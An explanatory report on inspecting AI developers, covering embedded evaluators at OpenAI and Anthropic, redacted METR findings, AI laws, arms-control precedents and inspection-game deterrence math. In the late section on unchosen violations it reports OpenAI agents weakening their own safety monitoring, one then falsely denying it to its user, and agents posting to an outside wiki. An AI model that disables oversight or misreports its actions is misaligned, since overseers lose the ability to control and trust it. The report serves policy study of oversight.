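The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. A delay is reasonable when the problem is a security hole. During a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and early publication could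 have shown others how to evade it. A delay would be harder to justify if it kept an unfavourable finding quiet until after a model's release.

The detailed terms differ, which affects what the public will learn. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They may not publish any results about internal-only models, so the public will get no direct account of the kind of model that worries Apollo most. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

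Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Without independent evidence, then, an employee's account that might have contradicted the company can be published only as another declaration by the company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a fact, Apollo may disclose the refusal, which at least puts the company's answer on record.

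In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said these arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. When employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation unless OpenAI has approved them in advance. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects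 to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it has agreed with OpenAI to plan a broader assessment for early 2027. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Refusals are useful evidence because an inspector who reports only what they saw may leave readers thinking they saw everything.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

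The most detailed example so far began before Anthropic's October announcement. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees.

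METR saw measurements from several stages of training, the compute used in each, test scores for unreleased models, staffing data and forecasts for a future model. Its staff worked from these records and from interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR's staff neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves, and that Anthropic could decline any request.

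METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence it could publish was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
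| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave the polls little weight because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

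#### What readers could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

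The public figures are consistent with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling of speed. METR's narrower judgement rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see, so anyone who accepts it is mostly trusting METR. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, because evidence that a company has found a way to speed up its research may come very close to describing the method. Coe and Vaynman would expect transparency to be most difficult in this situation. Disclosure was easier a few months earlier, when METR was studying a different question. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February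 to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models so that it could study whether agents inside the companies might misbehave. Apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) explains why secrecy is especially harmful in this field. Financial auditors can publish a short opinion because accountants largely agree on how to check a company's books. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. They can develop such methods only by arguing over evidence, so they need to see it.

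A compromise is to show the full evidence to a small group that can act on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audits to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, as Transluce will do with OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report.

Each additional reader of confidential material gives thieves another possible target. METR (2026) disclosed in an August security update that in March attackers had stolen a key to its paid access to public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

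#### Two versions of one report

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

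METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was accurate but understated the acceleration, and METR said that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

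METR found this by comparing the company's public statements with what it had written for a restricted audience. The comparison did not require understanding how any model worked. An inspector who can read internal documents can always make this check, and outside testing could not have replaced it.

The assessment also showed the weakness of relying on a developer's consent for access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A government under IAEA safeguards can also obstruct an inspection, but the agency has a legal right to inspect and can report the obstruction as a breach.

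### What the law requires

The law gives outsiders some rights that do not depend on a company's goodwill, but most of them concern reports rather than inspections.

| Law | Reports | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published safety framework; critical incidents within 15 days | No audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety framework; critical incidents within 72 hours | No audit required |
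| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | Risk assessments; serious incidents | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |

All three state laws put their main duties on large developers. California's also protects employees who report dangers. Under it, a developer may cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but must describe, as far as it can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, as METR did with the August report.

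The European Commission has stronger inspection powers. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers of the most capable models should also use independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They should report the most urgent incidents within two days.

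Members of the US Congress had made three major proposals by early December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to nuclear practice because it would station government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

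Resident government evaluators would solve two problems that METR had. The company would no longer be able to cancel an awkward check, and the government could act on evidence too sensitive to publish. But the government would have to find evaluators who could understand what they saw.

### Who should inspect?

Past treaties offer some guidance on who does the inspecting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They distinguished inspectors sent by the parties, those working for a body the treaty created, and those borrowed from an existing organisation.

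In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms, and an institution did the inspecting under 4.9%. In treaties among many states, an institution did so under 47.4%. This makes sense because mutual visits are harder to arrange among a hundred governments than between two, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The precedents favour mutual inspection for a two-country agreement like Daley's, but a global AI treaty would probably need its own inspectorate.

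In the same data, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. All ten clauses that forbade states to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of observation were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a global AI treaty should also protect such observation. This would be attractive because inspectors can count cooling towers in satellite images without entering a building that contains trade secrets.

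These figures count the mechanisms that governments agreed to, whether or not they worked. A mechanism that caught a violation counts the same as one that nobody ever used. Even in multilateral treaties, institutions carried out fewer than half of the mechanisms.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the data to propose a system with three layers. A global network would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit if they saw an anomaly, if a member state asked, or as part of routine checks on the largest sites. A large enough anomaly in compute would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because governments rarely accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. The trigger would have to allow for errors in compute accounting, or it would send inspectors to many innocent developers.

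Recruiting inspectors may be harder than designing the inspection system. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW, its counterpart for chemical weapons, earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits its staff to seven years, and an AI inspectorate with the same rule would train people who then leave to work for the companies it inspects.

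### Who pays the inspector?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mainly for analysing data. Transluce is not taking money from OpenAI either. This removes the most obvious reason to please the companies, but others remain. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

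Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

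METR's published work is some evidence against the charge of capture. METR criticized the August report, and in May it had concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because that report relied on a small and loosely worded survey (METR, 2026). These findings embarrassed the company somewhat but did not stop it from doing anything. No one has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator's finding would delay an important model.

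Other arrangements raise similar questions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, although governments can likewise reject individual IAEA inspectors. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

Paid audits will become more common once Illinois requires them. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, auditors who find little may win more business, even if all of them are honest. Suppose each auditor has an 80% chance of finding a certain flaw, and a developer can consult five before deciding whose report to use. If their results are independent, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one will miss the flaw.

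Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that would prevent this kind of shopping. They also call urgently for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A regulator could, for example, collect the fees and assign the auditors.

They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would have reason to fear missing a problem as well as upsetting a client. But the body would have to judge whether an auditor should have found a flaw in an opaque model. Without settled methods for examining such models, an auditor who missed a flaw could usually argue that any competent auditor would have missed it too.

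## When does the risk of being caught deter a developer?

Inspectors can prevent most violations even if they miss some, as long as developers expect cheating to leave them worse off. The likelihood of detection needed to deter a developer depends on what it could gain from a violation and what it would lose if caught.

The inspection games that help inspectors time their visits can also be used to calculate this. In the simplest version, which Avenhaus sets out, a party that follows the rules gets 0, one that violates them unnoticed gains d, and one that inspectors catch loses b. If P is the detection probability, a violation brings on average

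(1 − P) × d − P × b

Cheating is a bad bet when this is below zero. Collecting the terms in P gives d < P × (b + d), or

P > d / (b + d)

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a required safety review and releasing a model early. If inspectors catch the developer, it forfeits that money and pays a fine. For skipping the review to be unprofitable on average, the probability of detection has to exceed 100/101, or about 99%, if the fine is $1 million, but only 10% if the fine is $900 million.

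By the same formula, the fine b must exceed d × (1 − P)/P, which grows as detection gets worse. For the same gain of $100 million, the fine has to exceed about $456 million if P is 18%, and $9.9 billion if P is 1%. Heavy fines can therefore make up for weak tests only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

Officials and political scientists have often criticised such models for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating. In *Inspector Leadership*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) accept that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases, and ask which inspection strategies deter violations in the rest.

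### Gains that a fine cannot take back

A developer that hands over $100 million has lost its gain. But one that used forbidden research to get six months ahead of its rivals keeps what it learned, and probably its new customers, whatever it pays. If the violator keeps d and pays a fine F, a violation brings on average d − P × F, so deterrence requires

P > d / F

For a gain of $100 million and a fine of $900 million, this raises the threshold from 10% to 11%. If the fine is smaller than the gain, no detection rate is high enough. With a fine of $1 million, for example, a developer that was certain to be caught would still come out $99 million ahead.

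Catching a violation early helps deter it because the violator has less time to gain from it. In Avenhaus's game about visits during the year, the violator's gain grows steadily until an inspector finds the violation. Suppose it grows by $100 million a year and an inspection at the end of the year always finds a violation. With no earlier visit, the fine must exceed $100 million to deter a violation. Adding an equally reliable visit in the middle of the year halves this to $50 million, because no violation can then last more than six months. If the extra visit finds a violation only half the time, the fine must exceed about $67 million, even if the visit is timed as well as possible.

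*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) models a party that violates several times and keeps its earlier gains even if an inspector catches it later. The largest gain may come last, as when a thief finally has enough nuclear material for a bomb. A forbidden training run is probably similar, since an unfinished model is worth much less than a finished one. An inspector who stops the run halfway may therefore prevent most of the gain, while even a large fine a year later might not cancel it out.

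### What the maximum fines could deter

California's law on advanced AI models sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* sets the state's maximum from January 2027 at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a higher limit in the EU, allowing fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

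The table applies these maximums to a gain of $100 million, counting a euro as a dollar for simplicity.

| Law | Maximum fine | Detection needed if the violator loses the gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 99% | No rate is enough |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 97% | No rate is enough |
| EU, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | 87% | No rate is enough |
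| EU, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | 25% | 33% |
| EU, turnover of €30 billion | €900 million | 10% | 11% |

The two state penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that breached several duties at once could pay several fines, but reaching $900 million would take 900 of them.

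The comparison is a little unfair to the states, because much of what they punish would not earn a developer $100 million. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework. If leaving out a document saves a developer $100,000, a $1 million fine is enough to deter it if the chance of detection is just over 9%. A missing document is easy to detect. Breaking a safety framework could be worth much more, because following it might require the developer to delay its most valuable model.

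Both states considered higher penalties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million. In the example, the chance of detection needed to deter the developer would have fallen to 91% with a $10 million penalty and 77% with a $30 million penalty, both still too high for inspectors of an opaque model to achieve.

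An earlier Californian bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of compute to train, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million, which would deter at detection rates above 50% and 25% respectively. This seems a better design than a fixed sum, because developers spend more on compute when they expect to earn more from the model. However, the fine would still be too low for a cheap training run that produced a dangerous model.

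A violator may also lose more than the fine. If exposure would cost the developer $300 million in lost business, b is $301 million even in California, and the threshold falls to 25%. The developer would lose that business only if customers heard about the violation and cared enough to leave.

### Why an inspector might stop looking

So far the inspector has had no choices to make, but inspectors also respond to incentives. Avenhaus illustrates this with public transport in Munich, where the city's treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. If every passenger bought a ticket, inspectors would bring in no fines and the treasurer would have a good reason to dismiss them, but passengers would then stop paying.

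Avenhaus's game reaches a balance when the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and a check costs €0.60, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 1% travel without paying. Inspectors who can choose how many passengers to check would never eliminate that last 1%, because with fewer fare dodgers the fines would not cover the cost of checking.

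False alarms have the same effect even if inspections cost nothing. Suppose each false alarm harms both sides, the developer because it has to defend itself and the inspector because it loses credibility. Their incentives then go round in a circle:

1. If the developer always complies, inspections can produce only false alarms, so the inspector prefers not to inspect.
2. If the inspector does not inspect, the developer gains by violating.
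3. If the developer violates, the inspector prefers to inspect.
4. If the inspections are good enough, the developer prefers to comply, and the circle starts again.

Compliance is therefore not an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. The equilibrium is a mixture in which the inspector sometimes inspects and the developer sometimes violates. The developer's probability of violating is

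1 / (1 + R × P/α)

where α is the chance that an inspection wrongly accuses a developer that complied, P is the chance that it catches one that did not, and R is how many false alarms the inspector would accept to catch one violation. Take a test that catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly flags one harmless model in ten, and let R be 10. The developer then violates about 2% of the time. If the test wrongly flagged two harmless models in three, that would rise to 12%.

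False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because an honest developer can no longer count on getting 0. If a false alarm costs it f, the threshold becomes

P > (d + α × f) / (b + d)

With a gain of $100 million, a fine of $900 million and a false alarm rate of one in ten, a false alarm that costs $50 million raises the threshold only from 10% to 10.5%. One that costs as much as the fine raises it to 19%.

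The British sandbagging game shows how badly deterrence could fail with opaque models. Suppose a regulator performed only as well as the game's investigators, catching half of dishonest developers but wrongly accusing two-thirds of honest ones, and fined every developer it suspected $900 million. An honest developer would lose $600 million on average, and a dishonest one only $400 million. A larger fine would make honesty even less attractive.

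Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm harms the accused less than a real penalty would. This is reasonable when further investigation can clear the accused, as a new measurement of plutonium can. A developer would find it harder to prove that its model has no hidden ability.

### Announcing the rule in advance

The circle breaks if the inspector commits to inspecting. In another version of Avenhaus's game, the inspector does so, chooses only how readily to raise the alarm, and announces that choice before the other side decides what to do. If the announcement is credible, compliance becomes an equilibrium again. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, define it as announcing in advance which observations will lead to an alarm, and say that various international safeguards systems work this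 way.

In compute accounting, for example, suppose a secret training run would add two standard deviations to the compute a developer cannot explain. The run is worth $100 million to the developer, who loses that value and pays a $300 million fine if caught. A false alarm costs the developer $50 million.

| Alarm level (standard deviations) | False alarm rate | Detection probability | Detection needed | Developer's better choice |
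|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 25.0% | Violate |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 25.1% | Comply |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 25.3% | Comply |

The inspector's best choice is the highest alarm level at which the developer still complies, here about 2.67 standard deviations, because a lower level would only add false alarms. At that level the developer does equally well by complying or cheating, so a cautious inspector would set it slightly lower. The three-sigma limit that nuclear inspectors have traditionally used is too high to deter the developer in this example. It keeps false alarms rare but does not account for what the inspected party could gain by cheating.

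Avenhaus and Okada show that when an inspector checks repeatedly and both sides care how soon an alarm comes, the inspector can, under certain assumptions, judge a rule for raising alarms by the average time until a false alarm for an honest party and the average time until a real alarm for a violator. If checks are monthly and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 25% chance of detecting a violation, those averages are 100 months and four months.

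The announcement deters a developer only if the developer believes it. After years without a violation, inspections will look like a waste of money, and an inspectorate that can cut them will be tempted to. A law that requires a minimum number of inspections, with a budget that does not depend on how many violations they find, is more credible than a promise.

The inspector has to commit to a probability of visiting but keep the dates secret. In von Stengel's version, the inspector commits to a random schedule and the inspected party complies as long as some inspections remain, which is another reason not to fix the number of inspections in advance. For opaque models, the inspector also has to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew exactly which answers would trigger an alarm could train its model not to give them. Publishing the alarm level for plutonium does not carry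 this risk, since knowing it does not help anyone change how plutonium behaves.

### Will anyone carry out the threat?

Research on smuggled nuclear weapons suggests that inspecting a sample may deter very little without a severe penalty. Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, used public data to model terrorists deciding whether to hide a bomb in a container bound for the United States. Partial inspection could deter them in theory. In practice, inspectors would probably have to check every container unless the United States could credibly threaten severe retaliation. With such a threat, partial inspection might be enough. This result held when the researchers varied the model's assumptions.

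Inspection alone may not deter attackers who would gain a great deal from a successful attack with a bomb hidden in a container. Suppose an attempt costs them 1% of what success would be worth, and inspectors who open the right container recognise the bomb 90% of the time. Inspectors would have to open 110% of the containers to deter the attempt, which is impossible. If a failed attempt also brought retaliation whose harm to the attackers was four times the value of success, opening 22% would be enough.

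These percentages follow from formulas in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014). The paper adds a stage in which the government decides whether to carry out its threat. It may prefer not to if retaliation is expensive, if the public would give it little credit for retaliating, or if backing down would do little harm to its reputation. Attackers who foresee this will take the threat less seriously, so inspectors will have to open more containers.

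Terrorists are an extreme case, and an AI developer has much more to lose. But a government could easily find its own threat too damaging to carry out. It might rely on the developer's models for its defence, or fear that a harsh penalty would let another country take the lead. If a developer facing a maximum fine of $900 million expects to pay only a fifth of it, the chance of detection needed to deter a gain of $100 million rises from 10% to 36%. Deterrence depends on the penalty the developer expects when it makes its decision, whether or not authorities later impose it.

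### Gains and odds that nobody knows

Two other inputs to the threshold formula, the gain and the detection probability, are hard to estimate for AI. A few months' lead might be worth little if competitors catch up quickly, or an enormous amount if it helps the developer build its next model faster. With a fine of $900 million, a gain of $10 million requires a detection probability of only 1.1%, while a gain of $10 billion requires 92%. Regulators cannot tell whether their inspections deter anyone if they don't know which of these gains is closer to the true one.

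The developer does not know the true value either, so it acts on its own estimate. Executives convinced that their company is about to transform the economy may estimate a very high value, and they are also the people a fine is least likely to deter.

Deterrence also depends on how likely the developer believes detection to be. Without a reliable estimate of how often tests recognise a hidden ability, an inspector cannot prove to a sceptical developer that the probability of detection has reached the threshold. This uncertainty may deter a cautious company, which must allow that the tests may be better than they look. A company that has easily fooled similar tests in its own laboratory has less reason to worry.

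### Violations nobody chose

All these games assume that the violator knows it is committing a violation. A developer that believes its model is safe does not weigh the gain from a violation against the fine, so increasing P or b will not deter it.

OpenAI described a case of this kind in October 2026. Two of its AI agents had recently weakened the company's safety monitoring while working on other tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them, and one then falsely told its user that it had not. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not consider the two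 incidents its most severe.

As far as is known, nobody at OpenAI decided to weaken the monitoring. The threat of a fine might have led the company to protect it better, but only if someone had foreseen that agents doing ordinary coding work would interfere with it.

It is also hard to say how the law would classify such an incident. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), one type of "critical safety incident" occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An agent that disables an alert and later denies it might meet that definition, or it might have made two mistakes. To decide, someone would have to know why the agent did it, and OpenAI could not explain that.

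OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes earlier failures that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company's tests before that use had missed them. It paused access, built new tests, added monitoring and gave users more control, then restored limited access. A penalty for knowingly using an unsafe model would not have deterred the company from first using this one, because it learned of the failures only through that use.

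Game theorists have considered accidental violations, but mostly simple ones. Avenhaus mentions passengers who own a monthly ticket and leave it at home, and reports that including them does not significantly change the results. That is not very reassuring for AI, because a passenger can check for the ticket before boarding, while a developer may have no test that would reveal a flaw in its model.

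### Making ignorance expensive

Rules can still influence how hard a developer looks for flaws. Much depends on whether they punish only what it knew.

Under the laws in force, a developer's duties and penalties depend partly on what it knew. The EU can fine a developer only if it acted "intentionally or negligently". California exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, and its 15-day deadline for reporting a critical incident starts when the developer discovers the incident. These limits are fair to a company that made an honest mistake, but a developer that never investigates may never have anything to report. The words "negligently" and "reasonable" offer some protection against this because a court can ask what a careful developer would have found out, though that standard is still vague for opaque models.

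#### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model does even if it took every reasonable precaution. This cannot deter a developer from releasing a model with a flaw nobody knows about, but it makes searching for flaws more worthwhile. Suppose a testing programme costs $20 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%, preventing $30 million of expected harm. A developer that has to pay for accidents will run the programme, while one that does not will save the $20 million. Strict liability also gives a developer less reason to avoid looking for flaws, because not knowing about them is no defence.

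Liability also applies to violations that inspectors missed, since an accident may expose those violations. In the container models, retaliation after a successful attack has a similar effect. If attackers would lose more from retaliation than they would gain from success, the threat of it can deter them without any inspections.

Liability deters least where accidents are largest. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it will take less care than the full danger justifies. Victims might also struggle to prove that a particular model caused their loss. New York's law gives them no right to sue over violations of its rules and explicitly leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible.

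#### Duties to look

A rule can instead require developers to do the search. California's law makes large developers publish a framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A developer that fails to follow its framework can be fined.

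Inspecting whether a developer ran the tests it promised restores deterrence, because the developer knows whether it ran them and an inspector can check the records. But each company writes its own framework and can promise very little. A company can also run every test it promised and still miss a flaw in its model.

#### Rewards for disclosure

Once a developer discovers an unintended flaw, it can choose whether to disclose it. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Calcalist, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials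 had known of the incident for weeks before it became public. The company said the industry lacked clear standards for disclosure and promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour.

The original formula applies to this choice, with d now the cost a developer avoids by keeping quiet. If reporting an incident would cost $20 million in lost business, and the only extra penalty for hiding it is a $1 million fine, the developer will report only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 95%. Reducing the cost of reporting to $1 million lowers that threshold to 50%. California's law reduces the cost somewhat by exempting incident reports from public records requests, and the state's annual summaries will contain only anonymised information. The authorities may learn more as a result, although the public learns less.

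Employees can raise the chance of exposure. California requires developers to give yearly notice of their rights to the staff responsible for the most serious risks, and anyone who reports a danger internally can expect monthly updates on the investigation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Regulators could also reduce the penalty for the flaw itself when a developer reports it promptly. The reduction should not cover flaws created on purpose, because that would weaken the deterrent against deliberate violations.

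#### Penalties other than fines

Some penalties can remove an advantage that a fine would leave in place. If a violation put a developer three months ahead, a four-month ban on training or releasing new models would take away the lead. Governments could also bar a violator from public contracts or limit its chip purchases. Penalties could also target individual executives. An executive who receives only a small part of the company's gain may fear a ban from the industry more than the company fears a fine.

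Such penalties are severe enough to require better evidence than a suspicious test score. An honest developer wrongly banned for four months could lose its position in the market, and nobody could restore it. These penalties also suit deliberate violations better than unknown flaws. Executives who could lose their careers over anything a test found would have a strong reason to order fewer tests, unless they faced the same penalty for failing to test.

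## What happens after a violation is found?

Governments negotiating a nuclear test ban argued mainly about how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought they were neglecting what should happen after detection. He argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters only a violator who fears that the consequences will outweigh the gain. In January 1961 he raised the question for a wider audience in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?".

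Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, sets out Iklé's reasons for expecting a weak response. The injured government may not want to endanger larger plans over a violation it can no longer prevent. People around the world soon forget the violation. International organisations can help keep up the pressure, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses. Iklé therefore wanted governments to study how a violator might escape punishment as carefully as they studied how it might escape detection.

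Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. A restorative measure puts the injured side back where it would have been without the agreement, for instance by resuming its own tests. He expected this to deter little, because a violator gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off if it is caught. A punitive measure, such as a large increase in military spending, could leave the violator weaker than before it cheated. It deters more, but the injured side has to pay for it and risk a faster arms race.

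The same problem would arise if two countries agreed to limit AI training and one of them broke the limit. The other could resume training, but that would only restart the race, with the violator ahead.

Forty years after Iklé, Roberts found that governments had better tools. Many treaties now had their own bodies for handling compliance disputes, and the UN Security Council had taken on a role that Iklé hardly foresaw. But governments had trouble persuading one another. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that allies may dispute evidence partly because that is easier than joining in a punishment. They would find a suspicious test score from an opaque model even easier to dispute.

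### North Korea

North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material in May 1992. The declaration listed plutonium and liquid waste from fuel that North Korea said it had reprocessed in 1990, and inspectors took samples of both. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the results did not match the declaration and suggested that the country had more plutonium than it had declared.

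Inspectors had found the discrepancy within months. To resolve it, they asked to visit two sites that seemed connected with nuclear waste, one of them covered over and landscaped. In talks in late November, North Korean officials told the IAEA that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". In February 1993 the agency's director general demanded access under a procedure called a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

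WISE International reported that North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect. North Korea then claimed that it was no longer fully bound by the treaty. In a document circulated at the United Nations (1994), it argued that inspectors could check only whether anyone had diverted material since February 1993, but the dispute was about plutonium it might have made before then.

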